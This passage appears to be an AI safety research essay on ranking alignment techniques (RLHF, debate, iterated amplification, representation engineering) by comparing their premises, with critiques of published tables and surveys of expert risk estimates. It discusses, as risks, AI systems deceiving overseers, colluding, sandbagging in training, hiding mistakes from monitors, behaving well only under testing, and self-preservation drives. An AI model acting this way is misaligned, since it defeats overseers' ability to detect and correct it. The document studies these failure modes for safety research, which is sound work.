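A reader could instead rank the techniques by how many failure modes they have. Representation engineering and iterated amplification have two each, RLHF has five, and RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have six each. Debate has five or six and Scientist AI has between one and three, depending on how the unclear cells are resolved. Dung and Mai count this way when they call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising for having the fewest failure modes, but in their own table representation engineering has as few as iterated amplification.

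A count never contradicts a subset comparison, because a strict subset always has fewer members. But counting also ranks pairs where neither list is a subset of the other, by treating every failure mode as equally likely. For example, it puts iterated amplification well ahead of RLHF. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader is 90% sure developers won't pay for iterated amplification, gives each of the other failure modes a probability of 0.1, and treats them all as independent. Iterated amplification then has a 9% chance of working and RLHF a 59% chance. Someone who expected developers to pay could easily rank iterated amplification higher, so the subset test correctly leaves the pair unranked.

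### How easily the order changes

Subset comparisons don't depend on anyone's probabilities, but changing a single cell in the table can change the result. In explaining their table, Dung and Mai write that the AIs working on different subtasks in iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, yet the table marks iterated amplification as safe from both. Their discussion section doesn't settle the matter. They write there that deception may be a failure mode for every technique except debate and Scientist AI, but also that iterated amplification avoids the failure modes that RLHF and similar techniques share.

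This disagreement changes the result. According to the table, of the two approaches, only iterated amplification has the safety tax problem and only representation engineering has the deception problem, so they are incomparable. According to the text, iterated amplification has four failure modes, including both of representation engineering's, so representation engineering dominates it. The text's version seems slightly more likely to be what they meant. "May be prone" is hedged, but they hedge similarly about collusion in weak-to-strong generalisation, and the table still marks that as a risk.

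The text and table also differ on Scientist AI. In the text, capability growth is a failure mode, because a very capable system might become an agent anyway or manipulate people without being one. In the table, the entry is "unclear". If the text is right, Scientist AI can't dominate iterated amplification, since iterated amplification doesn't have that failure mode.

Less obviously, the premise about capability growth combines two conditions, the level of capability and the speed of progress. RLHF fails when systems become so capable that people can't judge their outputs, and Dung and Mai say the speed of progress isn't especially relevant to it. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation might keep working at very high capability if each generation of AI could supervise the next, but a sudden jump could leave the supervisor too far behind. The previous section's rule was to split a premise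 whenever one approach needs only part of it. Splitting this one removes RLHF's dominance over both techniques, because RLHF then has a failure mode that they lack. Someone who expects steady progress to extreme capability could reasonably prefer RLAIF to RLHF.

The table also leaves out failure modes that affect only a narrow family of techniques. Dung and Mai omit these on purpose because they want to know which techniques might fail together, and a weakness that only one technique has is less worrying for that purpose. But such a weakness matters in a subset comparison. For example, none of the seven columns covers representation engineering's need for stable internal representations, which RLHF doesn't share. Adding a column for it makes representation engineering incomparable with every other technique in the table.

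The choice of success event has an even larger effect, in the other direction. The safety tax column is about whether developers will use a technique, and the other six are about whether it works once they do. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects face less pressure to avoid the tax. A funder certain that its own project would accept the tax could delete the column, which would raise the number of strictly ordered pairs from five to 15. On the table's reading, iterated amplification would then dominate representation engineering, because iterated amplification's only remaining failure mode is dangerous generalisation. On the text's reading, representation engineering would still dominate iterated amplification, so for this funder two cells are enough to reverse which technique dominates.

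| Version of the table | Strictly ordered | Tied | Depends on an unclear cell | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| With the text's account of amplification and Scientist AI | 6 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| The same, with capability level and sudden jumps separated | 4 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| The same, with stable representations added | 0 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| As published, without the safety tax | 15 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

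Some cells are also open to dispute. Dung and Mai mark debate as safe from early deception, citing proofs that honest strategies can win. But Buhl and colleagues' safety case for debate lists exploration hacking as a major gap, and a deceptive debater that avoided certain strategies in training would be an example. In the published table, debate is incomparable with both RLHF and representation engineering. If the early-deception cell changed to "risk", debate's list would contain all of RLHF's and all of representation engineering's, so both would dominate debate.

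Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory and highly uncertain, and they didn't design the table for ranking techniques. The most robust conclusion is probably that representation engineering has fewer of the *shared* weaknesses than RLHF, RLAIF or weak-to-strong generalisation. This still holds after applying the text's corrections, splitting capability growth and removing the safety tax. Judging whether representation engineering is more likely to work overall requires assigning a credence to stable representations.

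### Worley's method

Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, tries to rank approaches by their assumptions. This attempt is older than Dung and Mai's table and closer to the purpose of a subset test. Worley starts from the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will turn out either very well or catastrophically, with little in between. Trusting a method that fails could therefore cause a catastrophe, while rejecting one that would have worked delays the benefits. Worley calls the first mistake a false positive and recommends choosing assumptions that make it less likely, even if that means rejecting some good methods.

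Worley argues in part that a plan with fewer assumptions is less likely to fail because there are fewer probabilities to multiply together. As a general rule, this has the same weakness as counting failure modes, since one doubtful assumption can make a plan more likely to fail than five safe ones would. The argument holds when every assumption on the shorter list is also on the longer one, as is initially the case in one of the paper's two examples.

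In the example, researchers must decide whether to assume that an AGI will have a mind. Some alignment methods work only on a system's algorithms and behaviour. Others would try to engage with its understanding of the world, roughly as one might reason with a person. The first kind should work whether or not the system has a mind, while the second also needs it to have one. The paper therefore concludes that it is less risky to assume the system has no mind. If the two kinds of method are otherwise alike, this is a subset argument, with "the system has a mind" as the extra premise.

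Worley then reverses the conclusion by appealing to Goodhart's curse, the tendency of a measure to diverge from what it measures when someone optimises for it. In colonial Hanoi, officials paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Worley argues that people who adjust an AI's algorithms until it looks aligned will similarly get an AI that only looks aligned. Methods that work only on algorithms and behaviour therefore need a demanding premise of their own, that optimising for apparent alignment also produces real alignment.

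If methods that engage with a mind don't need this premise, neither list contains the other, so the subset test can't rank the two kinds of method. Worley prefers the ones that engage with a mind because the Goodhart premise seems so unlikely to hold, which is a judgement about probabilities, not a subset argument. The reversal may also fail, because people using those methods would still have to pick the ones that seemed to work, and so would also be optimising for apparent alignment. The paper doesn't explain how they would avoid the curse. If they don't avoid it, both lists contain the Goodhart premise and the original subset argument still holds.

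### Worley's ranking of three approaches

In 2020, Worley used the method to rank three broad approaches by their risk of a false positive. Ambitious value learning ranked as least risky, followed by iterated amplification and then normative embedded agency.

Ambitious value learning means building an AI that learns what people want and gives it to them. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* defines it more precisely as using human behaviour to learn an explicit utility function, which is a numerical score for how good outcomes are. The AI then maximises that function. The aim is to capture what people care about well enough that the AI can serve them better than they could serve themselves. Normative embedded agency means building an AI whose rules for making decisions lead it to act in humanity's interests. Worley admits that this category is something of a straw man and that nobody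 is likely to try it by itself.

Worley's argument for ranking ambitious value learning above iterated amplification has the form of a subset argument. Worley reasons that both approaches need an AI to infer what people care about from observing them, but iterated amplification adds the risk that the AI starts optimising for other things as it grows more capable with each round. If this account of both premise lists were complete, the theorem would apply and the ranking would need no probabilities.

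However, neither list seems to contain the other. Iterated amplification needs people to steer the AI well enough at each round, and its supporters hope that an AI which is merely helpful and stays under human control will be enough. Ambitious value learning needs a full utility function that remains right when a powerful system maximises it. In the discussion below *What is ambitious value learning?*, its author adds that doing better than people requires a good model of their mistakes, since their behaviour doesn't always reflect what they want. An AI that only has to follow a person's guidance doesn't obviously need such a model. Each approach then has a premise that the other lacks, so they are incomparable by the converse theorem.

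Worley's short description of ambitious value learning also leaves out some of its premises. *What is ambitious value learning?* presents it as a way to define what an AI should do, and says it wouldn't be enough for safety without unlimited computing power and data. With ordinary resources, the AI might act on its utility function before it has finished learning that function, or the function might stop being valid in new situations. Iterated amplification may have similar problems, and a comparison that accounts for them in only one approach's premise list will produce a false subset.

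Iterated amplification's premises aren't a subset of normative embedded agency's, because amplification needs people to keep steering the AI through each round and normative embedded agency doesn't. The argument for ranking amplification higher instead compares how likely two different things are to go wrong. Worley says that amplification proceeds in small steps, so people can regularly stop and check the AI before it becomes too powerful to control. With normative embedded agency, researchers have to predict a long chain of consequences correctly at the start. This is a plausible reason to think errors are easier to catch in amplification.

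Worley also compares ambitious value learning directly with normative embedded agency, to check that the ranking isn't circular. Part of the argument is about subsets: Worley believes that a decision theory that produced an aligned AI would already include a rule for learning values, so normative embedded agency needs that rule and many others. But ambitious value learning also needs human behaviour to contain enough information about what people care about. An AI with suitable norms built in might not need this, so the premises of ambitious value learning may not be a strict subset. The rest of the argument counts places where something could go wrong, of which normative embedded agency has more because it requires a larger program. The check is also weaker than it looks, because if the other two comparisons used the same measure of risk and were both correct, this one would follow from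 them. Worley could have learned something about them only from a conflicting answer.

Even a perfect subset argument wouldn't quite establish the ranking, because the theorem covers only the probability of failure. A false positive also requires people to judge the approach safe and go ahead with it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A fails 30% of the time and reviewers catch half of those failures in advance. B needs all of A's premises and more, and fails 50% of the time, but its failures are easier to spot, so reviewers catch 90% of them. A's false positive risk is then 15% and B's is 5%, even though A dominates B on the probability of working.

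This matters for Worley's ranking because the chance to stop and check is the main argument for amplification over normative embedded agency, but Worley doesn't use it when comparing amplification with ambitious value learning. If amplification's regular checks catch enough failures, it could also have a lower false positive risk than ambitious value learning. Worley acknowledges that the descriptions aren't very specific and that critics might call them straw men, and says the main aim was to demonstrate the method.

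## Conditions a subset comparison depends on

The subset theorem is about the probability that an approach works, and it assumes that both premise lists are accurate. A comparison can therefore go wrong for reasons that don't appear in the lists, as Worley's ranking did by leaving out how easily people would notice a failure.

Suppose A needs X, B needs both X and Y, and a reader gives X a probability of 0.7 and X and Y together a probability of 0.56. These numbers are invented, as are those in the calculations below. By the theorem, A has a 70% chance of working and B has a 56% chance. But the theorem depends on seven conditions, and if any of them fails, B could be the better choice.

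### Success without the premises

The theorem assumes that B fails whenever one of its premises is false. Real approaches sometimes work anyway. If A works 10% of the time when its premise is false, and B works 50% of the time when at least one of its premises is false, then

P(A works) = 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.73

P(B works) = 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.78

and B wins despite its longer list. B moves ahead once its 50% figure exceeds about 39%. If the two approaches had the same chance of working without their premises, A would stay ahead.

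B can do better than A only by working when X is false. When X is true and Y is false, A still works, so B can at best match it. If B's 50% chance of working despite a false premise applies equally to both kinds of case, A gains 7 percentage points on B where X is true and loses 12 where X is false. Checking that B needs the premises it shares with A is therefore more important than checking that it needs its extra ones.

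This condition is easy to miss because Dung and Mai's definition of a failure mode requires only a non-negligible chance of failure. Two techniques can therefore share a failure mode even if one almost always fails in that situation and the other rarely does. For example, Dung and Mai write that a good enough feedback process might prevent deception in weak-to-strong generalisation, but they still mark early deception as a risk for that technique.

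A listed step can also turn out to be unnecessary. The Arbital entry *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example from the forecaster Nate Silver. In 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had to pass six stages and had at best a 50% chance at each. The sixth stage was the endgame at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates in the fifth that there was no convention fight.

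Sometimes it is fair to treat every step as necessary. The blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* defends a similar calculation about cryonics, which means preserving people after death in the hope of reviving them later. The calculation assumes revival would mean scanning the brain and running it on a computer. Its author gives physical revival less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect the tissue are toxic. Leaving out physical revival therefore makes little difference to the result.

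The same check works for alignment approaches. For each shared premise X, the compiler can ask a supporter of B how B might succeed if X were false. If there is a plausible way, X should become "X or the alternative" on B's list, and the subset relation usually no longer holds. If the alternatives are all very unlikely, the comparison is only slightly wrong.

### Choices that change the premises

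The theorem also assumes that X is equally likely whichever approach the developer chooses. Suppose X is the premise that the system hasn't learned to hide its mistakes from a monitor. Approach A trains the system to avoid whatever the monitor flags, while B only lets people read the monitor's reports. X might then have a probability of 0.5 under A and 0.8 under B. If Y also has a probability of 0.8 and is independent of X, B works with probability 0.64 and A with probability 0.5.

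Decision theorists call the missing assumption act-state independence, meaning that the state of the world doesn't depend on which act someone chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates it with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass or fail, so not studying seems to dominate. But suppose passing is worth 10, studying costs 1, and studying raises the chance of passing from 30% to 80%. Studying then has an expected value of 7, compared with 3 for not studying.

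Formal treatments of dominance usually state the assumption that the choice doesn't affect the probabilities of the states. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, adopts it for simplicity before defining when one decision dominates another. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, turn it into a test for using dominance. Someone must first find a way to divide the possible states of the world so that their probabilities don't depend on the choice, and one option must dominate under that division.

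"Depend" could mean either influence or correlation, and the philosopher Robert Nozick illustrated the difference in 1969 with Newcomb's problem. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would take only that box. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take one box average $900,000 and people who take both average $101,000. Yet taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the opaque box holds.

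Philosophers still disagree about what to do in Newcomb's problem. According to Schmidtz and Wright, Nozick cared about whether the choice influences the contents of the box, which it can't because the prediction has already been made. On that view, a correlation between the choice and a premise doesn't by itself invalidate a subset comparison. For example, companies that use B might have fewer deceptive systems only because companies with safer systems tend to choose B. In that case, switching from A to B wouldn't make a system less deceptive.

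With AI systems, real influence is a serious possibility. A capable system can adapt to its overseers, whereas a bridge's strength doesn't depend on which inspection method the engineers choose. During training, the system may learn which behaviour its overseers catch, and it might later work out from its instructions what they are checking. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) note in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that training a model against a monitor can weaken the link between the model's written reasoning and its actions, though they find that further training can restore much of that link.

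The repair is to rewrite the states so that they describe what would happen under each choice. Schmidtz and Wright show how with smoking. If the states are "you will get cancer" and "you won't", smoking seems to dominate for anyone who enjoys it. If the states are "smoking causes cancer" and "it doesn't", smoking no longer dominates, and the choice can't affect which state is true. The philosopher David Lewis generalised this idea with *dependency hypotheses*, which are complete descriptions of how the things someone cares about do and don't depend on their choice. For premise X there are four possibilities:

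| X would be true | Probability | A | B, if Y is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| whichever approach the developer chose | 0.45 | works | works |
| only if the developer chose A | 0.05 | works | fails |
| only if the developer chose B | 0.35 | fails | works |
| under neither approach | 0.15 | fails | fails |

These probabilities match the earlier example, since X is true with probability 0.5 under A and 0.8 under B. The third row is the only one in which B can succeed where A fails. If everyone in the comparison gives that row a probability of zero, the subset argument works again. If the aim is only to show that A is at least as likely to work as B, it is enough for X to be at least as likely under A as under B. The compiler should therefore check, for every shared premise, whether choosing A could make it false.

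### One label for two claims

Two lists can appear to share a premise when they use the same phrase for different claims, as in the earlier example of "human judgement is reliable". A debate judge has heard arguments from both sides, while someone rating an answer has usually seen only the answer.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar topic in technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one answer instead, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

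Debate had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the second change could be chance. A compiler therefore can't assume that a good judge of answers will also be a good judge of debates, or vice versa.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied what debate needs in order to work. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising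 them. The gap between the critic's ability to check solutions and its ability to produce them didn't predict whether debate would help.

Five pairings are too few to be conclusive, and Elasky and colleagues tested only problems with checkable answers. But the result raises a problem for Dung and Mai's hard-evaluation column, which is about whether checking is easier than producing. That column seems to combine several claims. RLHF needs people to be able to assess outputs, RLAIF needs an AI to be able to do so, and debate needs people to be able to tell which of two very capable systems is being truthful. If the column is split by who judges and what they see, RLHF no longer dominates a version of RLAIF that gets all its ratings from an AI. Debate can't dominate that version either, even if it is affordable.

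The same statement can also be easier to satisfy for a weak system than for a strong one. For example, "people can assess the AI's arguments" could be true of this year's system but false of next year's. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges heard from a single AI consultant that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, so their accuracy fell.

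Scoring two approaches on the same measure may not test the same premise for both. Many experiments use the judge's accuracy to compare debate with consultancy, which has a single consultant. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes a measure of how strongly a method rewards an AI for telling the truth. It argues that the accuracy comparison is incorrect because judge accuracy matches this measure for debate but not for consultancy.

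To catch these problems, whoever compiles the lists can write out each shared premise in full as each approach uses it, including who judges, what they see, and how capable the system is. If a sensible person could believe one version and doubt the other, the lists should include them as separate premises.

### Cost, usefulness and adoption

A can be more likely to succeed than B under every prior in a set and still not dominate B once the comparison includes costs. If success is worth 1, A's advantage disappears when it costs 0.14 more than B. That margin is smaller for readers who think Y nearly always holds when X does.

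Some of these drawbacks make an AI less useful. Dung and Mai point out that in iterated amplification, some tasks may be too complex for a person to break down, which would limit what the resulting AI can do. A useful approach with few drawbacks can still be unpopular with developers. If they would use A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.9, regardless of whether the premises are true, the probability that an approach is both used and works would be 42% for A and about 50% for B.

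Cost can also decide between approaches that perform equally well. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals from their debates, leaving only the critic's first statement, made no measurable difference to the judge's verdicts. A single critique cost less to run, so it was better value for helping the judge reach a verdict. They didn't test whether rebuttals help when developers use debate to train a model.

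The simplest way to account for cost is to subtract it from each approach's value in every combination of premises and compare the results. Adoption needs a separate premise for each approach, because "developers will use A" and "developers will use B" are different claims. Neither approach's list of premises then contains the other's, so the comparison needs probabilities unless the company is certain to use whichever approach it picks.

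### Failures that do different amounts of harm

Two approaches can fail equally often and do very different amounts of damage. One of the worst outcomes is false reassurance, Worley's false positive, which can lead developers to give a dangerous system more freedom than they otherwise would. Suppose success is worth 1, a failure that developers notice in time is worth 0, and a failure they miss is worth −2. If they miss all of A's failures and a quarter of B's, then

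EV(A) = 0.70 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.10

EV(B) = 0.56 − 2 × 0.11 = 0.34

If developers miss the same share of B's failures whatever their cause, B's advantage comes entirely from the cases where X is false and both approaches fail. These cases don't affect a comparison based only on the probability of success. A still dominates B if A's failures in these cases are no more harmful than B's.

Elasky and colleagues give a similar reason for not judging debate by accuracy alone. A judge that approves a wrong answer during training teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a correct answer only deprives the model of a reward. In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers it rejected stayed about the same.

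Safety tests can give false reassurance when the harm they look for is rare. In *red-team evaluations*, testers try to make a system misbehave. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the most that one test result can change someone's beliefs with a given testing budget. Suppose a system shows no harmful behaviour in 1,000 independent tests. That result is about 23,000 times as likely from a safe system as from one that misbehaves once in every 100 tests, but only 1.001 times as likely as from one that misbehaves once in a million tests, which would pass all of them 99.9% of the time. Kaur examined eight sets of tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

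An approach whose failures are rare and disastrous may look much like one that works. Whoever compiles the comparison can ask what developers would see if each approach had failed, and which other precautions they would drop if they thought it was working. The comparison should then give noticed and missed failures different values. If nobody can say what a failure would look like, it is safer to assume that developers would miss it.

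### Alternatives and layers

The theorem compares using A with using B, but developers usually combine several safeguards. The approach that ranks second on its own can add nothing when combined with the best one. Suppose a third approach, C, needs only premise Z, which has a probability of 0.3 and is independent of X. Alone, A has a 70% chance of working, B 56% and C 30%. B never works when A fails, so the chance that at least one of A and B works is still 70%. With A and C, it is 79%.

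Some layers also don't fit together. According to Dung and Mai, RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering mostly combine well, because developers can apply them to a model that already has most of its abilities. But debate and iterated amplification assume that the system gains its abilities and alignment in the same process. A company that already relies on the first group might therefore get more from a weaker approach that it can add to them than from a stronger one that would replace them. A team that plans to use several safeguards should compare whole combinations.

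### Lists with different amounts of scrutiny

B's list may be longer only because more people have looked for its weaknesses. Suppose a careful review finds that A needs a premise missing from its list. If B needs that premise too, the order doesn't change, unless the premise is Y under another name, in which case A and B tie. If B doesn't need it, the two approaches become incomparable. In that case, if the reader gives the new premise a probability of 0.7 and treats it as independent of X, A's chance of working falls to 49%, below B's 56%.

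People are bad at allowing for what a list leaves out. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment in which students saw a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how often each one was to blame. The full diagram had six named causes, such as battery problems, and an "everything else" category, to which students assigned 7.8% of failures. Other students saw a version with three of the causes missing. They should have assigned about 46.8% to "everything else" to cover the missing causes, but they assigned only twice as much as the first group. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought cars were less likely to fail to start.

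A long list can have the opposite effect. The psychology paper *Support Theory* (1994) reports that people judge an event to be more likely when its description lists several specific possibilities. An approach will therefore tend to look more likely to fail if its critics have spelled out 12 ways it could fail. This bias, like the one from splitting premises more finely, favours the approach that people have examined less.

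The overlap between two independent reviewers' lists gives a rough estimate of how many premises both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking and releasing some animals and then counting how many in a second catch are marked. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 of an approach's premises, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's premises. If the second reviewer also found about half of all the premises, there are about 20 in total. The two lists contain 16 different premises, so about four remain undiscovered.

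Software engineers have tried using this method to estimate how many defects an inspection of a document missed. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, the estimates were much too low and no version of the method was accurate enough. Premise lists probably have the same problem, especially if the reviewers have similar training and so overlook the same premises. Two reviewers can show that a list is incomplete, but a low estimate from them doesn't show that it is nearly complete.

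If the missing premises are about failures that appear in testing, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a more formal method. It calculates an upper limit on the probability of meeting a kind of failure that testers haven't yet seen, and the limit remains valid no matter when they stop testing. The number of kinds seen exactly once also helps estimate the chance of finding a new one. If 30 kinds of failure had each appeared exactly once in 3,000 tests, a standard estimate would put the chance that the next test reveals a new kind at about 1%. These methods assume that the tests resemble real use, so they can't detect a system that behaves well only while people are testing it.

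Even if reviewers spend similar effort on each approach, neither list will be complete. The compiler can add a final premise to each list stating that nothing else makes the approach fail. These premises differ between the two lists, so strict subset dominance no longer holds, but the reader can still work out how much the gap in scrutiny matters. A stays ahead if the probability that its list is complete, given that X is true, is more than 0.8 times the corresponding probability for B. For example, if the reader is 95% confident that B's well-studied list is complete, A stays ahead only if they are more than 76% confident that A's is.

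### The theorem with its conditions

The full version of the theorem says that A does at least as well as B under every prior if all of the following are true:

1. A works whenever all its listed premises are true, and B fails whenever any of them is false.
2. Any of these premises that would be true if the developer chose B would also be true if the developer chose A.
3. Every premise that appears on both lists is the same claim in both.
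4. The developer will use whichever approach it chooses, and A costs no more and is at least as useful when it works.
5. When both approaches fail, A's failure is no more harmful than B's.
6. The developer is choosing one approach or the other, with the same additional safeguards, if any, and these work equally well with both.
7. B also needs any premise missing from A's list.

A does strictly better than B under any prior that gives some probability to A working while B fails, so A dominates B over any set of priors that includes one of these. Condition 7 corrects condition 1, because an approach can work "whenever all its listed premises are true" only if the list is complete. It helps to check the two conditions separately, since people usually find missing premises by looking for new objections rather than by rereading the old ones.

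The checklist below applies the conditions to the claim that representation engineering dominates RLHF. That claim was the most stable kind of result from Dung and Mai's table.

| Check | Representation engineering (A) and RLHF (B) |
|---|---|
| Could B work if one of A's premises were false? | Possibly. Early deception gives RLHF only some chance of failing. |
| Could choosing A make one of its premises false? | Possibly. Dung and Mai worry that combining representation engineering with training could teach a system to deceive more effectively. |
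| Do shared premises mean the same thing? | Not entirely. With RLHF, dangerous generalisation includes honesty that doesn't carry over to new situations. With representation engineering, the main worry is better deception. |
| Is A as cheap, useful and likely to be adopted? | Not clearly. Both are cheap, but RLHF also makes models more helpful. |
| Are A's failures no more harmful? | Unknown. Developers might trust a misleading reading of the system's internals too much. |
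| Is the developer choosing only one? | Usually not. The two combine easily. |
| Did both lists get equal scrutiny, and is anything missing from A's? | Something is missing. Representation engineering also needs stable internal representations. |

The claim does not clearly meet any of the conditions. Close variants of a single method are better candidates for a subset comparison. For example, two versions of debate that differ only in whether they include rebuttals could use the same models, judge and tasks, which would satisfy most of the conditions. The main thing left to check would be whether a rebuttal ever wins a debate that would otherwise have been lost after the first critique.

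## Deciding which priors count as reasonable

Whether one approach dominates another depends heavily on which priors are in the set. By the converse theorem, subset dominance is the only kind of dominance left if the set contains every possible prior. With just one prior, every pair of approaches has a winner or a tie, but only people who hold that prior have a reason to accept the results.

Adding a prior to the set can undo a ranking, but it can't create one except between approaches that had tied under every earlier prior. People with a favourite approach can therefore cheat by excluding priors that count against it. In the earlier example, someone who wanted A to beat C would only have to declare Tom's prior unreasonable. To guard against this, whoever compares the approaches should fix the set, and write down the reasons for it, before working out which approaches win.

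Some priors are easy to exclude. A prior is incoherent if it makes X and Y together more likely than X alone, and it is out of date if it gives a low probability to something that has already happened. A huge number of priors pass both tests, so the compiler also needs a rule for choosing among them.

### Ranges from surveys

The most obvious rule is to ask a group of experts for their credence in each premise and count a prior as reasonable if it stays within the range of their answers. The compiler's own opinions then matter less, and other people can check the numbers. But the compiler still has to decide how much of the range to use. With the full range, one unusual respondent can set the limit. Using only the middle half of the answers avoids this, but it ignores a quarter of the respondents at each end, and some of them may be right.

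Using ranges also discards information about which credences each respondent holds together. Suppose Ana gives X a credence of 0.8 and Z 0.5, while Ben gives X 0.4 and Z 0.2. (The numbers in this and the other examples below are invented.) Both prefer A, which needs X, to C, which needs Z. The ranges are 0.4 to 0.8 for X and 0.2 to 0.5 for Z, so they allow a prior with X at 0.4 and Z at 0.5. C ranks above A under that prior, so A no longer ranks above C across the whole set of priors, even though Ana and Ben both prefer A. The compiler can avoid this by keeping each respondent's answers together, but that excludes the mixed prior, which may be reasonable even though neither of them holds it.

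### How far experts disagree about overall risk

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Some of this spread comes from different readings of the question. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

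One critic objected that the organisers had mostly invited people with a particular outlook, which the critic guessed covers about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers accepted that an event on existential risk selects for people who worry about it. Another commenter worried less about the invitations than about averaging leading thinkers with everyone else, and suggested checking whether the strongest critics of the consensus from each school of thought were there. This is probably the better test for building a set of priors, because the set needs to include the serious positions, however many people hold each one.

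A different group can give a much wider range. In an earlier forecasting tournament, domain experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) estimated the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. The middle 90% of their answers ran from about 0.0001% to 37%, excluding the seven people who answered zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates as high as 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It cautions that some people use such numbers for the risk of extinction and others for the risk of permanent disempowerment.

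The largest older survey is now mainly of historical interest. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that 1,321 of them answered a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher estimates. Opinion was already changing quickly. In the 14 months since the previous survey, the dates by which researchers expected AI to reach human-level performance had moved one to five decades earlier.

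Opinions may have moved again since February 2026. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Nanda's figure can be used directly as a lower limit on a set of priors, but Christiano's "meaningful risk" is hard to convert into a limit.

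### From overall risk to premises

Almost all of these figures are estimates of overall risk, which are little help in deciding which approach to back. Suppose two researchers both put the risk of catastrophe at about 25%. One gives dangerous misalignment a probability of 0.9 and safeguards a 0.28 probability of failing against it. The other puts these probabilities at 0.28 and 0.9. The first researcher gives AI control a 72% chance of holding against a misaligned system, while the second gives it 10%, so they could easily want to fund different work.

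*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the overall probability into four components. One scenario uses values of 0.95, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 to get a total of 73%, close to the 70% given by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Many other combinations would give the same total, and according to the paper, there are no known expert estimates of the components.

The survey closest to asking about premises is by Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and got 111 responses. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and four of the statements resemble premises:

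| Statement | Share who agree | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

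The groups nearly agree about self-preservation and disagree most about whether people could switch off a badly behaved system. This suggests they differ less over whether AIs will resist people than over whether that resistance would work, which is close to a premise of AI control. But safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, and most of them came from one fellowship in Cambridge.

The table also doesn't contain credences. If 35% of people agree with a statement, that doesn't mean anyone gives it a probability of 0.35. Many respondents would also have struggled to give informed credences about particular approaches, since 58% had either never heard of scalable oversight or had only heard of it. A survey about debate's premises would have to explain debate first or ask only people who know it.

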